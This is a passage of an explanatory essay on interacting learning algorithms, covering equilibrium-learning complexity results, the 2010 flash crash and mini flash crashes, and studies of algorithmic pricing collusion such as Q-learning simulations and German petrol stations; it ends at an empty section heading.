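For almost all games, then, some rule does lead the players to equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, by Oliver Biggar, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, describes two families of such rules. Under the simpler kind, the players move in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium from any starting point. The other kind divides the space of strategies into slices and blends the movements between them, so that several equilibria can attract play. Both are useless as models of learning because someone has to find the equilibria first.

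The paper's Impossibility Conjecture is that if some rule reaches equilibrium in every game, and each step of it is quick to calculate, then P = PPAD. The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a rule could have easy steps but need exponentially many of them.

The conjecture is true for the straight-line rules. Any two successive positions define a line that must pass through an equilibrium, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for finding any equilibrium on a given line. So if each step could be computed quickly, equilibria could be found quickly too. A second result covers any rule that comes with a quickly calculated measure of progress. If such a rule existed for all games, every problem in PPAD could be recast as a local search, in which a computer keeps moving to a better neighbouring solution, and most computer scientists doubt this is possible.

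The general conjecture may be hard to prove. An obvious strategy is to assume that a suitable rule exists, query its next step from various states, and calculate an equilibrium from the results. The paper shows that if P and PPAD differ, this strategy sometimes fails. For any efficient way of choosing the states, some game has a convergent rule whose next steps from those states could all have been calculated without querying it, so the queries reveal nothing new. The conjecture appears to be still open as of December 2026.

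### Players who adjust numbers

Training algorithms usually adjust numbers directly instead of choosing from a list of moves. Their usual target is a stationary point, where no player's payoff slopes upward in any direction that player is allowed to move. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, by Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (November 2026), identifies the ring obstacle in a simple game of this kind. In this zero-sum game, two players each control three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of two numbers. The game's stationary points form a six-sided loop and one separate point.

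Soleymani and colleagues proved that no continuous, deterministic method can both stay put at every stationary point and converge to the set of stationary points at a uniform rate from every starting point. The result covers ordinary gradient methods and the usual extragradient, optimistic and momentum versions, even if the step size changes over time. A similar result holds for approximate targets in all sufficiently similar games, so the impossibility does not depend on an exact coincidence.

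Soleymani and colleagues' theorem does not cover methods that select a single stationary point, so an engineer who needs only one can still look for such a method. It also does not cover methods that are random, make sudden jumps or keep moving along the loop. The obstacle cannot arise in ordinary zero-sum games with finitely many moves, because their equilibria form a set without holes.

A method that accepts any stationary point may still find none worth stopping at. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a two-player game with this defect. Close to the origin, the players' losses are approximately

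```
L₁ ≈ −x²/2 + xy
L₂ ≈ −y²/2 − xy
```

The terms in xy make the players circle, as before. The squared terms have the opposite sign to the penalties that acted like friction in the earlier example, so they push the players outwards. Far from the origin, other terms make both losses grow without limit, which pushes the players back in. The origin is the only stationary point, and both players can lower their losses by leaving it.

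Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and avoids those that are maxima of this kind. In this game, a reasonable algorithm must either diverge to infinite losses or keep moving for ever. A lone optimiser is never limited to these two outcomes, because a single smooth loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a minimum. Letcher also built a zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including the extragradient and optimistic ones, almost always fail to settle when their learning rates are small enough.

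A system that never settles can still be predictable. In the first game, two numbers describe the state, so smooth gradient descent ends up in a regular cycle from any starting point except the origin. Letcher left open whether similar games arise in practice, for example when engineers train image generators.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

In a chaotic system, forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras found a kind of unpredictability that remains even with perfect measurement. They first showed, in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021), that the replicator dynamics in a two-player game can imitate almost any smooth dynamical system, including the Lorenz equations, a famous chaotic system. A year later they showed that the dynamics can also imitate a computer.

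A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever halt. Andrade and colleagues carried this result over to learning in four steps:

1. They took equations that other mathematicians had developed while studying fluids. These describe movement on a 17-dimensional sphere that imitates a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. The starting point encodes the program and its input, and the path enters a certain region exactly when the machine halts with a certain output.
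2. They extended the movement to the 18-dimensional space around the sphere, so that all other paths approach it, and shifted everything so that the coordinates stay positive.
3. They treated each distinct product of coordinates in the equations as a species in a standard ecological model, whose populations then follow the same path.
4. They translated the ecological model into the replicator dynamics, with moves in place of species.

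Both players have the same payoff table and start with the same strategy, so a single list of probabilities describes them both. The original equations are polynomials of degree 58, and counting their possible terms gives an upper limit of about 10¹⁷ moves per player. Andrade and colleagues expect a much smaller game would be enough.

Suppose the starting point encodes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Working out whether play will ever reach the halting region would settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every starting point. Simulating the game gives an answer only if play reaches the region, because until then it could still do so later.

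Andrade and colleagues conclude that whether a system converges to equilibrium can also be undecidable, because convergence is a special case of reaching a region. This conclusion needs a further argument. Special cases of an undecidable question can be easy to decide, and the regions in their construction represent a machine's output, not equilibria. The theorem also requires exact starting probabilities and no random noise, and many particular games remain easy to analyse.

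The result is weaker for real algorithms, which update in discrete steps. Multiplicative weights only approximates the replicator dynamics, and Andrade and colleagues' bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a small enough learning rate, the algorithm can imitate a Turing machine that halts within a fixed number of steps if it halts at all, but running such a machine for that many steps shows whether it halts. They left open whether multiplicative weights can imitate every Turing machine.

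## What happened when trading algorithms met in real markets?

Mathematicians choose the games and learning rules in their proofs, so the proofs can't show how often the algorithms people use in practice destabilise one another. Researchers can check this in financial markets, because exchanges record orders and trades, often to the millisecond. In the United States, algorithms handled 92% of share trading by 2019, according to figures in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

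### How an order book works

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller is asking. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

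Suppose the book for a share contains these offers to buy:

| Price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 |
| $9.98 | 200 |
| $9.50 | 100 |

Suppose a market order to sell 550 shares uses up the buy orders at $10.00 and $9.98 and sells the last 50 shares at $9.50. The latest price is now 5% below $10.00, although no other trader has done anything. If the buyer at $9.98 had cancelled a moment earlier, an order to sell 350 shares would have had the same effect. A sudden price change therefore does not by itself show that algorithms were reacting to one another.

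High-frequency trading is automated trading at very high speed, in which traders usually hold positions only briefly. Some of these traders offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the spread when other traders accept both offers. Some also look for outdated offers. For example, if good news has just raised the price of one asset, an offer to sell a closely related asset at the old price may remain for a few thousandths of a second, and the first trader to accept it makes a nearly certain profit.

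*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports a pattern consistent with this in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Over 15,000 accounts traded it in early May 2010, and the 16 classified as high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume. These 16 accounts normally made 34% of the purchases that took up waiting offers to sell. Their share was 58% just before the price rose and 15% just after.

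High-frequency trading began growing rapidly in 2005, when American regulators changed the rules on how exchanges compete, according to *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* (2010). Since then, firms have spent heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals. One company was building a $300 million cable across the Atlantic in 2012 to save five thousandths of a second.

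Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured what this race costs other investors in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so the researchers obtained records from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade. In 2015, traders raced for an outdated offer about once a minute in each of the largest British shares. The winner was typically ahead by five to ten millionths of a second. A single race was worth only a few pounds, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in ordinary trading cost investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded, or roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

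### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that is largely reversed soon afterwards. The best-known one hit American markets on 6 May 2010. The official account comes from the staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives this sequence, in New York time:

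| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Worries about Greek government debt have pushed prices down all day, and few buyers are waiting in the order books. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders start selling the contracts they have bought. The E-mini falls by about 3% in four minutes. |
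| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly resell contracts to one another. They trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before. |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computers automatically pause trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall. |

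Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. They bought E-mini futures, which had become cheap, and sold the corresponding shares or funds. Their buying slowed the fall in futures, but their selling pushed down share prices.

Some shares fell much further than the E-mini. As prices became erratic, many firms' programs stopped trading, and orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to be used. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

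The mutual fund's program shows how two sensible rules can interact badly. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be about 2,700. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 60,000, the target would rise to about 5,400, although nobody wanted to hold more contracts than before. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from traders trying to sell what they had just bought.

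This feedback follows from the program's rule, but it is hard to say how much of the crash the feedback caused. To find out, investigators would have to know how all the other programs would have behaved if the fund had sold more slowly.

### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the fastest traders behaved differently during the crash. They had data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the buyer's and seller's accounts. They selected the high-frequency traders using only the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect which accounts were chosen. These were the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their holdings small.

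Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. While prices were falling on 6 May, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. These intermediaries could therefore absorb only a small part of the difference. Traders who could hold larger positions, probably including many arbitrageurs, bought most of the rest.

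Kirilenko and colleagues then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. The relationship during the fall differed significantly from that on the previous three days for the slower market makers, but not for high-frequency traders. The fastest programs continued to buy and sell quickly and keep their holdings small, and apparently didn't malfunction or switch to a special crash strategy. Their trading did not provide enough buyers for an unusually large sale.

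High-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was falling further. Kirilenko and colleagues also measured a correlation, and the fall lasted less than a quarter of an hour, so they could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Their data left out orders that never led to a trade, so they could not see who cancelled offers to buy.

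The result matters for predicting joint behaviour because engineers usually test programs one at a time. A high-frequency trader tested on the three days before the crash would have behaved much as it did during the crash, but the orders it met during the crash were different.

### Disputes about the cause

Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the regulators' emphasis on the mutual fund. It argued that the fund's program could not have pushed the price down because it only placed limit orders and waited for buyers. It also argued that the program made most of its sales after the price had begun to recover. The regulators' figures partly support this second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when trading paused. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the fund's records, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders.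 Limit orders can also affect prices, because buyers who take them are no longer available to other sellers.

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had repeatedly placed large orders to sell E-mini contracts at prices slightly above the market. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but the plea does not establish whether his orders caused the crash.

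Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that they did. They examined the E-mini order book at each millisecond, including waiting orders up to ten price levels from the best offers. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, but only at prices some way from the market price. On the days they sampled, such imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the mutual fund's sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the fall.

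This evidence is good but not decisive. An average over ordinary days might miss an effect that occurs only under stress, and Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may have monitored the distant orders and withdrawn because of them. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the programs.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to reach traders late at about the time the crash started, and the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted their data, and returned once they could tell which reports were old. But the rush of trading may also have caused the delays. The label appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to tell whether the label, the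 pause or both helped the recovery.

Another explanation is that trading in American shares and funds is split among many exchanges, while all E-mini trading happens on one. Ananth Madhavan found that the funds that fell to placeholder prices tended to have especially scattered trading. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the S&P 500 fund broke down during the crash. Fragmentation could explain why some shares fell to a cent while the E-mini lost only a few per cent, but it does not explain why the E-mini fell first. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reported that the E-mini slightly led the fund on the way down. This is only weak evidence that the crash began in futures, because futures prices usually move first anyway.

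These explanations can all be partly right. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". A comparison by Aldrich and colleagues suggests that heavy computer traffic alone was not enough to cause the crash. On 9 August 2011, nervous traders sent the futures exchange more messages than on any previous day, and the E-mini's price followed a similar path in the early afternoon to the one before the crash, but did not crash.

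### Jumps that last less than a second

Nobody can repeat the 2010 crash to test an explanation of it, but smaller price jumps are common enough to count. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that many of these jumps come from algorithms interacting too quickly for people to intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a search of American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The team found 18,520 cases, or about twelve per trading day.

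Price jumps that lasted over a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made them rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when the researchers included falls shorter than about 0.65 seconds or rises shorter than about 0.95 seconds. Because a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that a king is in checkmate, they interpret the change as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

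To explain the transition, they used a model similar to the El Farol bar, in which traders pick whichever of their strategies has done best recently. Very fast programs have to be simple, so there are few strategies to choose from. If 100 traders share 16 strategies, an average of about six use each one, and those six may all buy or sell together without intending to. In the model, this crowding produces sudden price jumps. But the model matches the data only loosely, since it does not represent order books, and the price records did not show who was trading or why.

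Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) replied with a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. American rules forbid an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one on another exchange, but they protect only the best price at each exchange, not the offers behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which the exchange fills immediately because the trader is also sending orders for the protected offers elsewhere.

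Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 100 at $9.50, and exchange B has buyers for 100 at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 200 shares on A and 100 on B. Exchange B fills its order at $10.00. Exchange A sells 100 shares at $10.00 and the other 100 at $9.50, even though B still had buyers at $9.99. The price on A has fallen by 5% because of a single trader's orders and the rule for sweep orders.

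Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 jumps from four unusually volatile months and classified 68% of them as the result of sweep orders. In another 5%, the exchange's own routing had a similar effect, and the rest fitted neither pattern. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in under 0.4 seconds, then immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in the fall, the last 57 were marked as sweeps.

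Johnson and colleagues had argued against explanations based on regulation, because rises and falls were about equally common and a rule about crashes should affect only falls. That argument works against a restriction on selling, but not against the routing rule, which applies to both buyers and sellers. The label on an order shows how the exchange filled it but not why the trader sent it, so several programs might have sent sweep orders in response to one another. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders, because of the speed and because ordinary investors can't send such orders, but had no data on who the traders were.

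Braun and colleagues found that a single order often causes most of a jump, which makes a chain reaction less likely in those cases. They also followed the 100 trades after each jump. About a quarter of the jumps had almost disappeared after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely. Most therefore differed from the 2010 crash, in which the main indices regained nearly all their losses.

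In the newest study, Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 price jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, among 100 frequently traded shares in each year. American Airlines shares had 444 jumps on one day in January 2021, during a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces people who had bet against a share to buy it. Most jumps happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when few orders were waiting. The spread usually widened beforehand, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading.

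Henrichs and colleagues conclude that cancelled orders leave gaps in the book, like the missing buyer at $9.98, and that an ordinary market order then moves the price across the gap. In their view, it doesn't matter whether the traders are people or machines. They think rapid reactions are an unlikely cause because trading was so light at the time. But a cancellation can also be a reaction, and they had only the best prices and the trades, not the full order book. Their evidence is therefore stronger against cascades of selling than against programs withdrawing because other programs have done so.

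Changing the routing rule could in principle test Golub and colleagues' explanation. If most jumps disappeared after the rule was changed to protect offers further down the book, the rule would be a more convincing cause than the crowding of strategies. The rule was still in force and controversial in 2025, according to the SEC's *Trade Through Prohibitions Roundtable Transcript*.

### Do fast traders calm or worsen extreme moves?

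Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes, using Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that identify high-frequency traders. When one share moved sharply, these traders on balance traded against the move, buying as the price fell or selling as it rose, which tends to calm a market. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, high-frequency traders traded in the same direction as the move.

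A limit on risk could explain both results. A firm that buys one falling share can offset the risk elsewhere, but if everything is falling, it reaches its limit and has to sell. Within minutes, the traders in the E-mini had also reached the most they were willing to hold. A study of isolated moves could therefore correctly find that fast traders make a market safer without showing how they would behave in a general crash. But the Nasdaq records cover only one exchange, so some of the same firms may have made offsetting trades elsewhere.

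### When one program is enough

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes an ordinary software fault. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. The setting that activated the new code on the seven servers activated an old function on the eighth. This function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but programmers had moved the part that counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders. Knight's system made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

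Other traders profited from Knight's mistake and their programs responded to its orders, but the old function would have kept sending orders whatever they did. Knight could have found the fault by testing its own servers. In the crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, investigators found no comparable fault in the fund's program, which sold at the rate its users had chosen. Even someone who knew the program's code could not have predicted the crash without knowing how other traders would respond.

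Later crashes often combine the two. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created one for $444 billion. British regulators reported in 2024 that Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Some European share indices fell much further than they would have if enough buyers had been waiting.

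The October 2014 swing in American government bonds had no such obvious trigger. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, even though regulators had introduced safeguards after 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may have become a normal feature of automated markets.

### How far the comparison goes

Trading shares several features with other systems of interacting optimisers. Firms adapt to one another. When high-frequency traders learned to detect and exploit large orders, many large investors moved their orders to dark pools, private networks that don't display offers before a trade. Firms also keep their strategies secret, and a crash can be over before anyone has time to understand it.

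Trading advantages don't last long either. Jonathan Hall, a former trader who served on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, remembers racing to trade on newly published economic figures early in his career. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, he says that no sensible person would now expect to make money this way. Machines became faster than people at these trades, and then had to compete with other machines.

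The adaptation mostly happens between trading days, when people rewrite their programs or move their orders. During a crash, many programs follow fixed rules. The mutual fund's program in 2010 kept the same 9% target throughout, and the fastest traders showed no clear change in behaviour. A survey by the Dutch financial regulator, cited by Hall, found that trading firms widely used machine learning, but mainly simple statistical methods for predicting short-term prices. Flash crashes are therefore good evidence that feedback between fixed rules can destabilise a system, but much weaker evidence for the cycles and chaos that mathematicians have proved for learning rules, because there is little sign that the programs were learning during the crash.

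Markets also have a public price, which makes trouble easy to notice, since a share price of one cent for a large company is obviously wrong. The price also gives traders a reason to correct mistakes by buying what has become too cheap. Many other groups of algorithms have no equivalent signal. But a shared signal can also make matters worse, because programs that respond to the same price may all sell at once.

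An exchange can also stop everyone at once. The five-second pause worked in a market with a single exchange, so trading could not continue elsewhere, although the late-data labels may also have helped the recovery. Algorithms that interact across many companies' computers usually have no such switch, so the 2010 crash may make other systems look safer than they are. It may also make them look more dangerous than they are, because simple trading rules were common, and a program that learned during the crash might have found a better response. Such a program might also have found a way to profit from making the crash worse.

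### Traders that learn

Hall's speech is mainly about this possibility. He imagines two kinds of trader built on deep neural networks, which learn complicated patterns from data and are hard to interpret. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is really worth, buys when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders are about to do and trades ahead of them.

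Val would improve prices in normal times, so it would draw money from less successful traders. Hall expects firms to converge on similar models trained on similar data, until most of them react alike. As competition shrank the gains from each trade, firms might also borrow more to keep up their profits. Such a market would work well until something happened that the models had not learned to handle, and then the models would all be wrong at the same time. Hall compares this with the late 1990s, when many firms copied the mathematical methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

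Neural networks might also react sharply to tiny changes in their inputs. Hall cites a well-known experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, but a network confidently identified it as a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly turn a decision to buy into a decision to sell heavily. A person can see that the network has mislabelled a photograph, but someone looking at a list of prices might not be able to tell whether the network had made a mistake or detected something important.

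Flo raises a different danger from the high-frequency traders of 2010, which may have worsened the crash as a by-product of limiting their risk. If Flo made its largest profits in unstable markets during training, it could learn to amplify shocks because doing so had been profitable. Nobody would need to program this behaviour, and it might not show on ordinary days. Hall also warns that such traders might learn to collude.

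Hall presents this as a thought experiment. He said in May 2024 that he was not seeing these risks in the market, though AI has advanced a great deal since then. He also thought new models might at first make markets more diverse, if firms used different data or traded over different periods. He expected that they would later become more alike, but called this an intuition.

There is also more existing evidence for the danger from Val than for the danger from Flo. Traders already react alike when they have similar risk limits, so the danger from Val extends a known problem. The danger from Flo requires a program to learn that instability is profitable, and real crashes are too rare for it to learn much from them. It could practise more in a simulated market, but what it learned would carry over to real markets only if the simulation were realistic enough.

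Hall wants firms to train and test such programs among other adapting programs, to search for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks, and to keep a person in charge who can switch them off. He also recommends limits that stop a program when its losses grow too large. Such limits protect the firm that uses them, but they can cause trouble if many firms set them at similar levels. Suppose ten firms hold the same shares and each sells when the price has fallen by 5%. A 5% fall then triggers ten sales at once, which may push the price down far enough to trigger other firms' limits. A regulator who checked each firm separately could miss this risk, because each firm's safeguard is sensible on its own.

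## Can adapting algorithms settle on an outcome that nobody programmed?

A flash crash is disorderly, but interacting programs can also surprise their owners by behaving very regularly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking over $1 million for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. The Register (2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

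```
0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684
```

Because this number is above one, the prices had no upper limit. They rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $23 million in about 55 days. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. If bordeebook's multiplier had been below about 1.0017, both prices would have fallen towards zero.

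Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, while bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Neither program learned, so anyone who knew both multipliers could have forecast the price to the cent. Forecasting is harder when programs develop their own rules.

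### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. If each firm charges its best response to the other's price, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In every period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The program remembers only the two prices from the previous period.

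The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an estimate of the total future profit from charging price p in situation s, where a situation is a pair of last period's prices. There are 225 situations and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

```
new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [profit now + δ · (highest Q in the next situation)]
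```

α is the learning rate, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the firm earns 0.3 and the highest estimate in the next situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2) ≈ 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information. It does this less often over time. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, it picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

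Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Yet across 10,000 combinations of settings, the firms' average profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded. If both had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that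 had been forced to cut its price lost money overall.

After small cuts, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further. Calvano and colleagues also made the programs short-sighted, so that future punishment had little effect on their choices. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. These tests are good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

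Someone who knew the programs' code could have forecast from earlier runs that prices would be high, but not which prices a particular pair would reach, because that depended on the history of their random experiments. In the main example, the two firms settled on one shared price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly repeating every two periods.

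### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show whether this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers but also lets software monitor every competitor.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from four signs, which Clark and Ershov (2023) describe in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The signs were how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified,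 and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. A manager who expects higher profits might be more willing to pay for it. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since headquarters may have helped with the cost. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by about 15%. The percentage increase in the pump price is much smaller. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 15% increase would add just over 1 cent.

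Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, isolated stations should have benefited too, so it probably raised them by weakening competition. In markets where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

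This resembles what Calvano and colleagues found, though the evidence is indirect. The researchers could not inspect the software or confirm who used it, and a brand may have changed other policies at the same time. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that algorithms can reach high prices without punishment, so regulators could not prevent them just by banning algorithms that punish.

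Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer in each round. Prices are whole dollars up to $10, the cheaper seller gets the sale, and ties are split evenly. Seller B charges $10 half the time and $5 half the time, at random, and never reacts to anything. Seller A uses a learning algorithm with low regret, so it ends up with the price that does best against B's mix:

| A's price | How often A makes the sale | A's average revenue |
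|---|---|---|
| $10 | 25% | $2.50 |
| $9 | 50% | $4.50 |
| $5 | 75% | $3.75 |
| $4 | 100% | $4.00 |

A learns to charge $9. B makes the sale whenever it charges $5, so it earns $2.50 on average, and the buyer pays an average of $7. If the sellers had kept undercutting each other, the price would have fallen to a dollar or two. B would not earn more by always charging $8, because A would then learn to charge $7.

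B can do better by using more prices. If prices are measured as fractions of the monopoly price, B can choose its price at random so that it exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 to 1. A then earns 0.37 on average whatever it charges in that range, and B can make a price just below 1 slightly more profitable for A than the others. B then also earns about 0.37 on average, so the buyer pays about 0.74 of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure, 2/e, numerically, but the fractions they could prove are smaller.

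They also proved that high prices result whenever one seller uses any low-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. If the first seller's algorithm also has low swap regret, the second can use a fixed mix of prices that gives neither seller a reason to change algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that the researchers at first thought this case unrealistic, because they expected the learning seller to switch once it noticed its rival profiting at its expense. But the two sellers earned nearly the same.

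Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and two colleagues say a seller is not colluding if it approximately best-responds to market conditions. B fails this test because always charging $8 would have earned it $8 a round against A's actual prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that a regulator who checked both sellers' swap regret would therefore catch B. If both sellers have low swap regret, prices must be competitive.

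Aaron Roth, who worked on the proof with Arunachaleswaran, doubts that the law could treat B as an offender. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta Magazine, and that has not been illegal. A shop that picks prices from a fixed list may not know that it is influencing a competitor's algorithm.

### Steering a known learning rule

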